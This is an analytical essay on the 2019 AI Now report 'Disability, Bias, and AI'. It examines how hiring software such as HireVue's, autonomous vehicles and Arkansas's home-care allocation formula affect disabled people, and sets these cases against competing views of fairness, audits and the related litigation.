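# Hiring tools, disability benefits and autonomous vehicles in the 2019 report "Disability, Bias, and AI"

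## The report and three views of why automated systems fail disabled people

*Disability, Bias, and AI* (2019), by Whittaker, Alper and colleagues, is a 32-page report on how artificial intelligence (AI) affects disabled people, through systems ranging from software that ranks job applicants to cars that must recognise pedestrians. The AI Now Institute at New York University, which studies the social effects of AI, published it on 20 November 2019. Until then, research on bias in AI had mostly dealt with race and gender. The authors wanted to include disability, and came to think that it fits badly into the methods researchers had developed for studying race and gender.

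The report came out of a workshop that AI Now, the NYU Center for Disability Studies and Microsoft convened on 28 March 2019. The thirty listed participants were disability scholars, AI developers and researchers in human-computer interaction. Eleven people signed the report, seven of them from NYU or AI Now and one from Microsoft Research. They drew on the workshop discussion, disability scholarship, other people's technical studies and the press, and ran no experiments. The strength of each claim therefore depends on the source cited for it, and some of those sources are large literature reviews while others are anecdotes.

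The US senator Elizabeth Warren cited the report in her platform on disability rights, and NYU Steinhardt, in a notice also titled *Disability, Bias, and AI*, described it as a paper that Professor Mara Mills had co-authored. Mills is a historian of technology and a co-founder of the Center for Disability Studies. Her documented contribution is a presentation of terms from disability studies, which she and Sara Hendren of Olin College gave at the start of the workshop and which the report summarises in its opening pages. Mills's own term, "assistive pretext", describes how developers justify a technology by its use to disabled people, raise money on that basis, and drop those users once a larger market appears. She told IEEE Life Members (2023), a group within the engineers' association IEEE, that she keeps meeting such claims in grant applications, patents and advertisements. Often, she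 said, the claims are pure speculation, or the inventors want disabled people only as testers. The report's historical example, which rests on her archival research, is the telephone company AT&T, which publicised its work with deaf people on devices such as the sound spectrograph but had little interest in serving them.

An assistive pretext concerns motive and money, so testing how well the product works would not reveal it. The passages on hiring, vehicles and data are the joint work of all eleven authors, and nothing in them points to Mills in particular.

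### The medical and social models

In the medical model, disability is an impairment, illness or disorder in the individual, and doctors judge it against a biomedical standard of the normal body. In the social model, environments and attitudes disable people, and interventions should target society.

In *AI Fairness for People with Disabilities* (2018), Shari Trewin, an accessibility researcher at IBM, describes an employer's online test that treats the time each applicant takes as a sign of skill. A blind applicant who uses a screen reader, a program that reads the page aloud, may be slow because the test is badly designed. Under the medical model, the cause of the slowness is blindness, while under the social model it is the test. *Considerations for AI Fairness for People with Disabilities* (Trewin, Basson and colleagues, 2019) adds that the same test would not hinder a wheelchair user.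 Whether a person is disabled thus depends partly on the task, which is a problem for any statistical method that needs each person labelled as disabled or not.

Whittaker and colleagues accept the social model only in part. They note that the two models are hard to tell apart in practice, and that a strict social model plays down bodily experiences such as chronic pain, which a ramp does not relieve. This matters for a system that allots care, because it has to determine what a person cannot do unaided, and a strict social model offers little help with that.

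Trewin defines disability much as the social model does. She follows the United Nations convention on the subject and calls it a mismatch between the available infrastructure and what an individual needs. Her disagreement with "Disability, Bias, and AI" is therefore about what data and engineering can achieve.

### Norm and outlier

A machine-learning model learns patterns from many examples and uses them to sort new cases. The pattern it learns as typical is the norm, and a person who departs from it is an outlier. Whittaker and colleagues consider this central to how AI systems work, and they connect it to an older argument in disability studies. The scholar Lennard Davis argued that the problem lies in how a society constructs normality, and that the disabled person becomes a "problem" only as a result.

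"Norm" can mean the average or the standard people ought to meet, and "Disability, Bias, and AI" moves from one sense to the other rather quickly. A speech recogniser trained on little stuttered speech will transcribe it badly, but that error is not a judgement on people who stutter. The average becomes a standard when an institution makes a job, a benefit or a right of way depend on the output, because people can then lose out for being far from the average.

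Trewin explains the mechanics more exactly. Analysts often treat outlying data as noise and discard it. Even if they keep it, the dataset may include too few people with a given type and severity of disability for the model to find a pattern. Including rare cases also makes the learning task harder and can produce a complicated model that overfits its training data. Developers therefore prefer simple models, which predict poorly for outliers. Trewin and colleagues describe another kind of outlier, a person whose data look like somebody else's. An applicant who is slow because of the keyboard produces the same record as one who does not know the answers, so a developer searching for unusual data points will not find it.

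### The better-data view

On the better-data view, systems fail disabled people mainly because data and tests leave them out, and the main remedy is to include them. Trewin traces bias to past discriminatory decisions, groups missing from the data, and stand-in measures such as test time. Her best evidence that inclusion works comes from race and gender. After researchers found that commercial face-analysis systems made far more errors on black women than on white men, IBM rebalanced its training data and cut the disparity roughly tenfold. Roughly one American in five has a disability, so a representative dataset would include many disabled people, but not many with any one kind of disability. Trewin concedes that balancing the data is harder for disability than for gender, race or age.

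She then asks what fairness would mean, using an imaginary vacancy with 1,000 applicants, 50 of them disabled, and software that chooses 20 for interview. If the software receives no information about disability, an inaccessible test can still eliminate the five applicants who rely on screen readers or magnifiers. If it must instead select disabled and other applicants at the same rate, 2 per cent, it will choose one disabled person. That person could be a wheelchair user while all five applicants who rely on screen readers or magnifiers fail, and the check would not detect this. The check also requires someone to know who is disabled, but US law forbids employers to ask applicants whether they are.

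Trewin leans towards "individual fairness", the idea, which she takes from the computer scientist Cynthia Dwork and colleagues, that people who are similar with respect to the task should get similar outcomes. An auditor can test for this without knowing who is disabled. But the approach depends on how similarity is measured, and if that measure includes test time, the old bias returns.

Trewin and colleagues turned these ideas into advice for every stage of development, drawing on an October 2018 workshop of 40 advocates, disabled people, researchers and practitioners. They advised developers to identify likely outliers at the start, bring them into the team, check whether data cleaning has removed their data, and test the finished product with them. They also said that people should be able to opt out of AI-based interpretation, correct the data about them and dispute a decision, and that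 a human should be able to override the model where it is unreliable. Defenders of the better-data view are therefore asking for more than bigger datasets. They expect the data to fall short, and Trewin wrote in 2018 that "there will always be outlier individuals."

### The structural view

Whittaker and colleagues accept that missing data can do serious harm. But they argue that adding data cannot fully solve the problem, because the fault also lies in what a system treats as normal, what it is for and who controls it.

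The report's argument about the norm begins with how fluid disability is. Disability includes asthma, depression and post-traumatic stress disorder, it can come and go within a day (the report cites Trewin for this), and much of it is invisible. New categories in a dataset will not capture that variety, and filling them may take more surveillance. The report also claims that extra data strengthens the majority pattern and leaves outliers more remote, so that "no amount of 'additional data' can solve this problem." This is too strong as a general claim, because data that developers collect from the people a model fails can change what the model learns, as IBM's correction showed. The narrower claim that no dataset will cover every way of being disabled still holds, and Trewin agrees with it.

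A better argument is that the labels in training data can be wrong. *What is the Point of Fairness?* (Bennett and Keyes, 2019) discusses Trewin's paper, among others. Cynthia Bennett is also one of the eleven AI Now authors. Whittaker and colleagues quote the paper on software that diagnoses autism. Such software learns from children who already have a diagnosis, and doctors have diagnosed white boys more readily than others. An apparently objective tool may then wrongly classify a child who does not resemble them as not autistic, and she may lose access to support. More records of the same sort would reinforce this mistake. To correct it, developers would first have to find the children whom doctors overlooked, which no training procedure does.

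Purpose and control do not depend on the quality of the data. Whittaker and colleagues identify the "user" of a hiring system as the employer who buys it, while the applicant is harmed by its errors. They estimated in 2019 that only about five US companies had the computing power, data and staff to create AI at scale, and wrote that the people subject to it had few ways to contest a result. They do not say in detail what control by disabled people would look like, and they call the idea of developing such systems with disabled people "a troubling provocation".

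The two groups knew each other. Trewin and Jutta Treviranus, who co-wrote Trewin's 2019 paper, both attended the AI Now workshop, and Treviranus commented on the report before publication.

### The standardisation view

Vendors and public agencies ask instead whether a fixed procedure is fairer than the varying human judgement it replaces. HireVue, which sells interviews scored by software, offers employers a "standard, structured, and fair" way to screen applicants, in both its *2025 Explainability Statement* (2025) and its *AI Short Form Explainability Statement* (2026). In the 2025 statement, the company argues that candidates can be lucky or unlucky in the interviewer they get, and that one interviewer may mark the same answer differently at different times of day. With software, every candidate gets the same questions and is scored by the same criteria. Kevin Parker, then HireVue's chief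 executive, told the Associated Press that the aim was to replace "people's gut instinct", in a story carried by Fortune (2021).

Agencies reason similarly about care. The Arkansas Department of Human Services says in *Arkansas Independent Assessment (ARIA)* (2024) that an algorithm will "produce the exact same result to ensure consistency and eliminate interviewer bias." In June 2018, the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported in *DHS told to apply disabled care tool* that a federal Medicaid official had ruled out "a subjective methodology such as professional discretion" for allotting home care hours in the state.

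Disabled people have good reason to take this seriously. Trewin cites a field experiment in which applications that disclosed a spinal cord injury or Asperger's syndrome received 26 per cent fewer positive replies from employers, although neither condition was likely to affect job performance. Human discretion produced that gap, and a procedure that ignored the disclosure would prevent at least this form of discrimination.

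A hiring test can be consistent without being valid. If it measures an applicant's disability instead of their ability to do the job, it screens out the same people every time. Binns and Kirkham (2021), in *How Could Equality and Data Protection Law Shape AI Fairness*, argue that disability needs a fundamentally different approach to fairness from other protected characteristics, because discrimination and data protection law apply to it differently. Employers often have a legal duty to adjust a procedure for a disabled applicant, and treating all applicants identically can breach that duty.

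A formula still involves discretion, because people choose its questions and weights. In *Calculated Need*, Upturn examined the algorithms that determine eligibility for home and community care in Mississippi, Missouri, Nebraska, New Jersey and Washington, DC, and called them "subjective political tools that vary across states". Each algorithm may still be entirely consistent within its own jurisdiction.

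### Would an accurate system still wrong disabled people?

The three views differ on whether greater accuracy would solve the problem. Trewin sees the usual wrong as an error, such as software judging a capable applicant incapable, so a correct result would remove most of the complaint. The standardisation view sets an even lower standard, because a system only has to do better than the interviewer or the nurse. "Disability, Bias, and AI" argues that accuracy can leave the wrong in place or even make it worse. For example, software that infers disability from people's behaviour, without their having disclosed it, exposes them more reliably as it becomes more accurate.

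Another of the report's examples is the Amazon warehouse, where software sets how fast people must work to keep their jobs. In a survey by a New York workplace-safety group, 80 per cent of workers at the Staten Island site felt pressure to work faster, and over 60 per cent had sleep problems they attributed to the job. The survey cannot isolate the software's effect, but the objection to the system would stand even if it counted every parcel correctly.

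Trewin and colleagues partly agree. They write that detecting a stutter so that software can pass the recording to a better speech recogniser may be acceptable, but that using the same detector in a job assessment could be discriminatory and possibly illegal. The detector serves a different purpose in each case, although its accuracy is the same.

The structural view should be strongest where people disagree about what the system should get right, which makes it weakest on vehicles and strongest on benefits. Nobody disputes that a car should detect a person in the road, and accuracy there is most of what a wheelchair user could ask for. The target in hiring is more open to dispute when the employer defines "a good worker" by the staff it has already promoted. Hours of care are more contentious still, because a formula can accurately reproduce what a state is willing to pay for and still leave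 someone without the help they need.

Whittaker and colleagues discuss hiring for about two pages, nearly all of it on HireVue. Autonomous vehicles get two shorter passages. One attributes the danger to wheelchair users to missing training data, while the other describes models that did no better after further development. Collecting data about disability gets its own chapter. Disability benefits hardly appear. One of the opening questions notes that AI already informs decisions about who requires care and who receives the benefits of citizenship, and a footnote mentions a government proposal to check claimants' social media posts. The report omits the Arkansas dispute over home-care hours, which AI Now had described in *Litigating Algorithms* in September 2018, although the dispute involves a norm, a purpose and a question of control.

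## Hiring: interviews scored by software

In 2019 HireVue was selling recorded video interviews to large employers such as Goldman Sachs and Unilever. An applicant answered set questions alone in front of a camera, and software scored the recording. According to Whittaker and colleagues, HireVue and the employer built the scoring model by basing their picture of a successful worker on employees the employer had already rewarded and promoted. Software extracted features from each video, including speech patterns, tone of voice and facial movements, and the model turned them into a score. The employer used the score, together with other assessments, to decide who went on to the next round.

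Alex Engler explained what this meant for disabled applicants in *For some employment algorithms, disability discrimination by default*, an October 2019 article for the Brookings Institution. Suppose a firm's best salespeople tend to lean forward with one arm on the table. The model will learn to reward that posture as a sign of ease with people. An applicant who is equally at ease but whose body shows it differently gets no credit. This pushes the applicant towards the middle of the ranking, which is low enough to be rejected because employers turn down most applicants for any job.

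Engler's remedy is better training data, drawn from many people with diverse disabilities. He thought this would take a tremendous effort, because HireVue had more than 200 models for different jobs and each would need its own examples. The data would also be limited if a model learns from people who have already succeeded at a firm, because its examples of disabled people can only come from those the firm hired and promoted.

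Jim Fruchterman and Joan Mellea made a harsher claim in a 2018 report for the technology nonprofit Benetech. Fruchterman introduced the report in a post, *Employment, Disabilities, and the Role of Technology* (2018), as a study of the barriers and opportunities that technology creates for disabled jobseekers. In the passage that Whittaker and colleagues quote, Fruchterman and Mellea write that HireVue's method "massively discriminates" against many people whose disabilities affect the face or voice, including people who are deaf or blind, have speech disorders or have survived a stroke. This is a plausible deduction from how the method worked, but the passage contains no pass rates for any of these groups.

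Outsiders could hardly have calculated such rates, since HireVue did not open its systems to them. Whittaker and colleagues see the same obstacle to lawsuits. To prove a pattern of discrimination, an applicant needs results for many candidates, which the employer has no incentive to share.

### What a face says about competence

The report's scientific objection applies to every applicant. Whittaker and colleagues write that no scientific evidence supports a meaningful link between a person's facial features, tone or speech patterns and their competence as a worker. They say the same about using software to read emotion from a face, citing *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (2019), a research review by the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues. That review does not settle the question of competence, because a facial movement could in principle predict a worker's sales without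 revealing what the worker feels.

HireVue provided better evidence on competence. *HireVue drops facial monitoring amid A.I. algorithm audit* (Kahn, 2021) reported figures from Lindsey Zuloaga, the company's chief data scientist. She said nonverbal data contributed about 0.25 per cent of a model's predictive power in most cases, and only 4 per cent even for jobs with a lot of customer contact.

Yet in 2019 HireVue's chief psychologist had told the Washington Post that facial actions could make up 29 per cent of a person's score, a figure that Engler repeats in his Brookings article. The two numbers measure different things, weight in the score and contribution to accuracy, and may describe different models. If both are right, an applicant's face could change the score a good deal while adding very little to its accuracy. That would disadvantage someone with facial paralysis after a stroke,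 with almost no benefit to the employer.

### A patent for detecting disability

In August 2018 HireVue applied for a patent on "Detecting Disability and Ensuring Fairness in Automated Scoring of Video Interviews" (published as US20190057356A1). According to the abstract in Justia's *Patents Assigned to HireVue*, software identifies past interviewees who have a particular disability and labels the others as not having it. It combines features that distinguish the first group into a "digital fingerprint", then maps the fingerprint onto the data of someone in the second group and measures how that person's job performance score changes. For example, if adding the speech pattern of stroke survivors lowers an applicant's score when nothing else has changed, the model is penalising that speech pattern.

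Whittaker and colleagues describe a further use, in which the system would search later candidates' videos for the same patterns and adjust the scores of those it "detected" as disabled. HireVue's stated aim was to reduce discrimination. The researchers object that the system would diagnose people without their consent, by methods with no scientific grounding, and that nothing guarantees an employer would use the result to help those people, especially if another use were more profitable.

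This objection is strong against detecting disability in live applicants, because the software would give employers an answer, possibly a wrong one, to a question they may not legally ask. It is much weaker against the test itself, which a developer could run on recordings from disabled volunteers without guessing at the health of any actual applicant. The test also addresses a real problem, since nobody can check a model for disability bias without some way of knowing whom it affects. But it assumes that people with the same disability share a distinctive pattern, when many of them will be outliers even within that group.

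HireVue received the patent on 22 February 2022, but owning a patent is not evidence that a company uses the method. By 2025, HireVue had stopped scoring tone and mannerisms, which much of the detection would depend on.

### From faces to transcripts

HireVue dropped facial analysis in stages. Maurer (2021), in *HireVue Discontinues Facial Analysis Screening*, dates the decision to March 2020. The company stopped building visual features into new models but removed them from existing ones only as each came up for annual review, a process still under way in December 2020. HireVue announced the change publicly on 12 January 2021 in *Industry leadership*, where Zuloaga (2021) explained that language analysis had improved so much that visual data added no significant predictive power. HireVue's Kevin Parker told Kahn that the extra value was not worth the concern people felt about bias, and neither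 he nor Zuloaga gave disability as a reason.

The company had also faced outside pressure from EPIC (2021), a US privacy organisation that had complained to the Federal Trade Commission about its opaque algorithms and facial recognition. EPIC welcomed little in the announcement because HireVue still planned to analyse applicants' speech, intonation and behaviour. The company has since stopped analysing intonation as well. In its 2025 statement, HireVue says its interview scoring uses only what the candidate says and ignores facial expression, body language, surroundings and tone of voice.

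The scoring now has three steps. A transcription system from Rev.ai turns speech into text. A language model converts the text into 768 numbers that represent its meaning. A statistical model then turns those numbers into a score for one of 19 competencies, such as adaptability or communication. HireVue trained the scoring on the judgements of about 60 human raters. Two or three of them marked each recorded answer on a five-level scale. Across the 19 competencies, the software's scores correlate with the raters' at 0.69 on average, so they account for about half of the variation in the human scores.

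The model for these interviews now matches answers to trained raters' idea of a good answer, whereas the norm the 2019 report attacked was resemblance to people whom a firm had promoted. The raters' standard is easier to inspect and defend. But the 0.69 figure measures agreement with raters, not success at work, so it cannot show that the raters judge unusual speakers fairly.

When HireVue cleaned its training data, it filtered out answers with audio problems or too few words, and it re-scored or removed answers on which the raters disagreed widely. Any developer would want consistent data, but applicants with atypical speech seem more likely than others to give answers like these. Trewin and colleagues had warned developers to check whether cleaning removes such applicants' data.

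Transcription is the other weak point. HireVue found that Rev.ai got fewer than 10 per cent of words wrong on average in US English, against 15 to 25 per cent for the rival systems it tested. HireVue compared error rates by country of origin and by ethnicity, but not by disability. If the software detects too little content in an answer, because it is very short or the speech is unclear, a human reviews it. This protects applicants whose speech the software cannot transcribe at all, but is less likely to help those whose answers are transcribed at full length with the wrong words.

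HireVue concedes that its systems might be less able to give high scores to atypical candidates. It replies that human interviewers might not have chosen them either, that an employer can always watch the video, and that the games and other questions offer more chances to do well. Zuloaga made a similar point to the South West Londoner, saying that the variety of disability challenges every way of evaluating candidates. The comparison with human interviewers is fair, but the option to watch the video helps only if employers use it. In the case that HireVue's own auditor examined in 2020, the highest-ranked candidates went on to an interview, the lowest-ranked were rejected, and a person reviewed only those in between.

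### Screening out and reasonable accommodation

The Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA), which covers employers with 15 or more employees, has two rules that protect individual applicants and apply to hiring software. An employer may not use a test that screens out or tends to screen out a disabled person unless the test is job-related and consistent with business necessity. The employer must also provide reasonable accommodation, a change to the procedure that lets a qualified applicant show what they can do, unless the change would cause undue hardship. A typing test for a job without typing would break the first rule if it eliminated someone with a hand tremor. Refusing captions to a deaf applicant for a spoken interview could break the second, even if the interview were an excellent test for everyone else.

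In May 2022 the EEOC, the federal agency that enforces laws against workplace discrimination, issued guidance on how the ADA applies to hiring software. Its examples include video interviewing software that evaluates facial expressions and speech patterns. The legal duties come from the ADA itself, so they do not depend on the guidance.

HireVue leaves most accommodation to the employer. In its sample notice, applicants can click a button that relaxes the time limits and removes strictly timed games from the assessment. For anything else, they must contact the employer, who decides. On its help pages, HireVue recommends human intervention because impairments vary so much, but it also lets customers switch off the extra-time request. Some customers accept answers in sign language, which the software does not score. Applicants can refuse AI scoring and have a recruiter mark their answers on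 the same five-level scale instead.

These are real alternatives, and for a deaf signer human review may well be the best one. But it returns that applicant to the varying human judgement that HireVue says its software protects people from. Applicants also can't tell whether they need an accommodation unless they know what the software measures, and asking for one usually means disclosing a disability to a prospective employer. HireVue's help pages cite one reassuring result, a study in which autistic candidates scored the same as general graduate applicants. The study tested the company's games, so it doesn't show how autistic candidates would score in interviews.

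### What an audit can miss

Vendors usually answer accusations of discrimination with an audit. HireVue commissioned one from ORCAA, the consultancy of Cathy O'Neil, a mathematician known for her criticism of algorithms. ORCAA's *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020) concludes that HireVue's ready-made assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues". The auditors looked at one use of one product line and accepted HireVue's word that it had made the promised improvements. HireVue checked scores by gender, age, race and ethnicity, but it often had no data on disability because employers tend not to collect any when people apply.

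Even with that data, small numbers would be a problem. Take an invented example. Of 10,000 applicants, 20 are deaf. Six of the 20 pass, or 30 per cent, against 4,990 of the other 9,980, or 50 per cent. An auditor asks whether chance could explain a gap of 20 percentage points. The overall pass rate is 49.96 per cent, so the standard error of the gap is

√[0.4996 × 0.5004 × (1/20 + 1/9,980)] ≈ 0.112.

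The gap is 0.20 ÷ 0.112, or about 1.8 standard errors. HireVue uses the conventional 5 per cent significance level, which requires 1.96, so the result is not statistically significant. If the true pass rate for deaf applicants were 30 per cent, the test would detect the problem in only about 42 per cent of such hiring rounds, those in which five or fewer of the 20 passed.

The EEOC's "four-fifths rule" instead treats a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as a sign of adverse impact, and here the ratio is 0.6. But HireVue wants at least 50 people in each group before it regards a sample as robust. According to ORCAA, HireVue would class a low ratio in a small sample as inconclusive, advise the employer not to use the assessment to disqualify anyone, and monitor the scores or gather more data. This is sensible and better than a significance test alone, but it requires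 somebody to know which 20 applicants are deaf.

Better data would help a great deal. Combining three identical rounds would bring the number of deaf applicants to 60 and increase the gap to about 3.1 standard errors. Putting all disabled applicants into one group would instead hide the gap. If the original round had 1,000 disabled applicants, and the 980 who are not deaf passed at 50 per cent, the group's pass rate would be 49.6 per cent and the gap would almost disappear. The ADA does not require an applicant to prove a statistical gap, because a test can unlawfully screen out one person, but that person still needs evidence of what the test measured.

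### Trying the tests with disabled people

Researchers who cannot get employers' data can ask disabled people to take the tests. Luria, Scherer and colleagues (2024) did this in *Screened Out*, a study for the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group in Washington. Between November 2023 and May 2024, they had 17 disabled people attempt up to eight assessments each, then interviewed them about the experience. Eleven were seeking or likely to seek hourly work, and six were lawyers or law students. The assessments included personality tests, timed games and a video interview in which software analyzed facial expressions.

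Most of the blind and low-vision participants found that their screen readers could not interpret the assessments. Of the seven people with vision disabilities, only one could complete a test of attention that used moving pictures. Two completed an arithmetic game, scoring in the 1st and 3rd percentiles. Five of the seven participants with cognitive disabilities either could not finish a test of workplace judgement or scored in the bottom quarter. One participant said the experience "felt like it was a test of, 'how disabled are you?'" Some participants thought remote interviews taken in their own time could be useful if a human supervised the process, but most doubted that design changes could overcome the bias.

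The study cannot show how often such tests reject disabled applicants, because its sample is small and Luria and colleagues used test-preparation sites whose versions may differ from those that employers buy. But their results on access do not depend on a large sample, since a test does not measure arithmetic if a screen reader cannot read the question. The case against the scored video interview is weaker, because it rests mainly on what participants thought of it. Kameswaran, Hong and colleagues also relied mainly on participants' opinions, which they gathered in focus groups and interviews with 19 disabled people about AI hiring interviews. Participants objected that these interviews centre on "normative characteristics", leave applicants knowing less than employers, reduce their autonomy and intrude on their privacy.

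The same problem arises earlier in hiring when employers use general-purpose language models to sort résumés. Luria and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Glazko and others in which résumé sorters built on OpenAI's GPT-4 were biased against résumés with awards or activities that suggested a disability. This bias arose without data on applicants' faces, voices or test times. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so the study is evidence that such bias can arise, but it does not measure bias in current systems.

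### The Intuit complaint and other legal tests

The fullest account of one applicant's experience with HireVue is an allegation in a complaint against HireVue and the software company Intuit. Public Justice (2025) reports that it, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and two other organisations filed the complaint with the EEOC and the Colorado Civil Rights Division on 19 March 2025. They acted for D.K., a Deaf Pawnee woman who had worked for Intuit in several tax seasons.

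The ACLU's *Complaint of Discrimination* (2025) states that D.K. had earned a bonus every year and had led a team of about 400 tax associates. Her manager encouraged her to apply for promotion to seasonal manager in 2024. She had already warned Intuit's accessibility team that HireVue might exclude disabled applicants. She asked for human captioning of the interview, and Intuit told her that the software had subtitles. When she began the interview, she found no subtitles and had to rely on her browser's less accurate automatic captions. Intuit rejected her in August. She then received feedback to give more concise answers and to "practice active listening".

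The complaint, which is not a finding against either company, makes two separate arguments. The argument about captions concerns accommodation and would stand even if no software had scored D.K.'s answers. The argument about scoring is less direct. The ACLU cites a study in which several speech recognition systems got half the words wrong, on average, for deaf and hard-of-hearing speakers, but it does not say that Rev.ai's was among them. It also does not have D.K.'s transcript or score. She inferred that HireVue's software had produced her feedback from its return address and generic wording. She asked Intuit for her personnel file in October 2024 and had received only a few documents by the time of the filing, a difficulty Whittaker and colleagues predicted.

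The ACLU also argues that HireVue is liable as the employer's agent, a theory that a court has considered in *Mobley v. Workday*. Derek Mobley alleges that Workday's screening software rejected him from more than 100 jobs because of his race, age and disabilities (anxiety and depression). In July 2024 a federal judge in California allowed the case to proceed on the basis that Workday may have acted as the employers' agent. In May 2025 she let other applicants join, but only for the age claim. She did not decide in either ruling whether the software discriminates.

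Since February 2025, Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has prohibited systems that infer people's emotions in the workplace from biometric data such as facial expressions, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban would cover an interview tool that read emotions from applicants' faces. It would probably not cover HireVue's current scoring, which is based on transcribed words, and it would not help a deaf applicant whose words the software had transcribed wrongly.

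## Benefits: home-care hours set by a formula in Arkansas

The Arkansas home-care case comes from the AI Now Institute's *Litigating Algorithms* (2018), which describes a workshop for lawyers and researchers who challenge government algorithms in court. The case can be used to test the 2019 report's concern about who receives care.

Arkansas used the formula in ARChoices, a programme of about 8,800 people. It is part of Medicaid, the US public health insurance for people on low incomes, and it pays aides to help people at home who would otherwise qualify for a nursing home. A state nurse used to ask about 30 questions and then choose each person's hours of care, according to *ARChoices*, a handout from Legal Aid of Arkansas, whose lawyers represented recipients. The limit was 56 hours a week in the programme for disabled adults under 65 and, in practice, 48 in the one for older people. In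 2013 the state introduced a questionnaire of more than 280 questions, but nurses still chose the hours.

They lost that power in January 2016, when a formula called Resource Utilization Groups (RUGs) began using the answers to place each person in one of 23 groups, each with a fixed number of hours. Most people could get fewer than 40 hours a week, but those who needed, for example, a breathing machine or intravenous feeding could get more. The official maximum rose to 81 hours, but by September 2016 nobody had qualified for it.

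Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, uses a wheelchair and has stiff hands, had been getting 56 hours of home care. An aide arrived at 8 a.m. to help her out of bed and into the bathroom, returned at lunch, and came again in the evening to put her to bed, where she stayed for 11 hours. When an assessor visited in 2016, Dobbs's condition had not improved, but the formula gave her 32 hours. She started working out whether to give up trips to church or a clean house.

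A state review in May 2016 found that 47 per cent of recipients, about 4,000 people, had lost hours. The state released no figures on the size of the cuts or of other people's increases. By 2017, about 100 people had approached Legal Aid. Most had been getting at least 40 hours and had lost between 20 and 60 per cent of that time. This suggests people with the greatest needs lost the most, although people with large cuts are also the most likely to call a lawyer.

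### Omissions, coding errors and the budget

*Litigating Algorithms* distinguishes a system's framework, the assumptions about what matters, from the software that applies it. Under the Arkansas framework, only about 60 items on the questionnaire affected the hours, so most of what the nurses recorded was not used. Kevin De Liban, the Legal Aid lawyer who brought the cases, found an amputee whose assessor had recorded no foot problems. That answer was literally correct, so a more careful assessor would not have helped. The question made sense only for people with feet, and the amputee was an outlier. De Liban's example does not establish whether the answer reduced the amputee's hours, or by how much.

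Nurses scored people's ability to do tasks such as eating from 0 (independent) to 6 (totally dependent). For some people, scoring a 3 instead of a 4 on one of a handful of items meant dozens fewer hours of care a month. De Liban also said that catching pneumonia could move someone into a group with less care. Brant Fries, a University of Michigan professor who helped design the method, denied this.

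The coding errors emerged at a federal trial in October 2016, when De Liban asked Fries to work out the correct group for one recipient, Ethel Jacobs. After a break, a lawyer for the state admitted that the software had used the wrong calculation and said the state would restore her hours. The software vendor had installed a version of the formula that did not account for diabetes. Fries later found that this error had disadvantaged about 19 per cent of recipients. The vendor had also miscoded cerebral palsy, which produced wrong results for hundreds of people, most of whom got too few hours.

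*Litigating Algorithms* attributes the failure to identify cerebral palsy and diabetes to the framework. A coding mistake better explains the failure for cerebral palsy, because the vendor's president admitted to one. The omission of diabetes is harder to classify. New York had chosen to keep using the version without it, and Fries called the choice between the two versions marginal and refused to call it an error.

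Perfect code would still have left open how much care to fund. The method sets the groups' needs in proportion to one another, and the state decides how many hours those proportions are worth. In simplified form, the hours for a group are

hours = base × weight of the group.

If three groups have weights of 1, 2 and 3, a base of 10 gives them 10, 20 and 30 hours a week, and a base of 14 gives them 14, 28 and 42. The assessment of relative need is equally accurate with either base, but people in the third group get 12 fewer hours a week if the state chooses the lower one. Arkansas set the hours itself and admitted in court documents that it had lost the data behind them, so nobody could check why someone in Dobbs's group should get 32.

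Technical experts at the AI Now workshop said that such systems tend to "mask or legitimize the policy decisions that create them." Better evidence for this comes from Nebraska. *Automation and the Fight for Healthcare* (Osman, Paul and Weil, 2025) quotes minutes of meetings between the state's Medicaid agency and the consultants building its eligibility algorithm. The consultants offered to adjust the algorithm so that fewer current recipients would qualify.

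### A fixed rule

People wrote the Arkansas formula's rules in advance, and the rules did not change in response to data from Arkansas. Because the formula did not use machine learning, the case cannot show whether Whittaker and colleagues are right that a model learns the majority's pattern and leaves outliers even further from the norm. Adding the records of a thousand amputees would not have helped, because somebody had to rewrite the question.

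The Arkansas case is much better evidence for the report's argument about purpose and control. The state chose the method and the hours, a vendor wrote the software, and recipients learned of the change when their care was cut. None of this requires software that learns a norm from data, so concern about AI in benefits should extend to old and simple formulas.

An expert can trace a result through a fixed rule, which is an advantage over many learned models. Fries did so in court. But the head of the state division responsible for ARChoices and his senior staff testified that they did not understand the formula and knew of nobody in the department who could explain it.

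### The case for the formula

The Arkansas Department of Human Services says the federal government approved ARChoices on the understanding that the state would use "an objective tool" to allot hours. A spokesperson had argued that the old system was open to favouritism. State officials say the new programme also eliminated a waiting list of 554 people. If nurses had been giving some people more hours than they needed while others waited, moving hours to those waiting could have been fair.

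Recipients replied that nobody had produced evidence of favouritism in Arkansas. The state's strongest document is the federal email of June 2018 that ruled out nurses' discretion. De Liban told the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette that the email was a reply to a "very short and slanted" letter from the state and that federal regulations did not require an algorithm. The email does show that the state needed federal approval to return to the old method, but not whether officials would have accepted a formula with room for exceptions.

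The claim of consistency also applies only to the formula, which always turned the same answers into the same hours. A nurse still had to choose the answers. De Liban said that people whose condition had not changed had received wildly different scores, while Fries said studies suggest such differences are rare.

Fries, who designed the method, makes a better case for it than Arkansas did. In *What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care*, he argues that studies support this way of allocating care and that it lets officials do what they can with limited money. But he did not defend the rigid version that Dobbs encountered. He recommends letting people keep their old hours or changing them gradually, and giving staff some room to adjust the result. He says Arkansas ignored this advice, and he called what it did "really stupid".

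Fries is less convincing on transparency. He accepts that most people cannot easily understand the formula, but says the same is true of his washing machine and that the public will have to trust the experts. The owner of a washing machine can see whether the clothes are clean, but Jacobs could not see that her hours were wrong, and the department did not notice either until she sued.

Appeals did not provide much of a check either. A state legislator told the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette that, according to information he had seen, 281 people had appealed over two years and nine had won. Thomas Nichols of Disability Rights Arkansas explained that an appeal could succeed only if the notice was inadequate or the nurse had recorded an answer wrongly. He said patients had lost even when doctors testified that they were likely to die without more hours.

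### What the courts decided

Jacobs sued under the Medicaid Act and the Due Process Clause of the Constitution, which requires fair procedures when a state takes away a benefit. On 1 November 2016, in *Ledgerwood et al v. Gillespie*, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Arkansas ruled in her favor on notice and ordered the state to explain cuts in plain terms, with specific reference to the method and to the person's health. The court rejected her claim that the state lacked "ascertainable standards", or clear rules for its decisions. The state changed its notices and kept using the formula.

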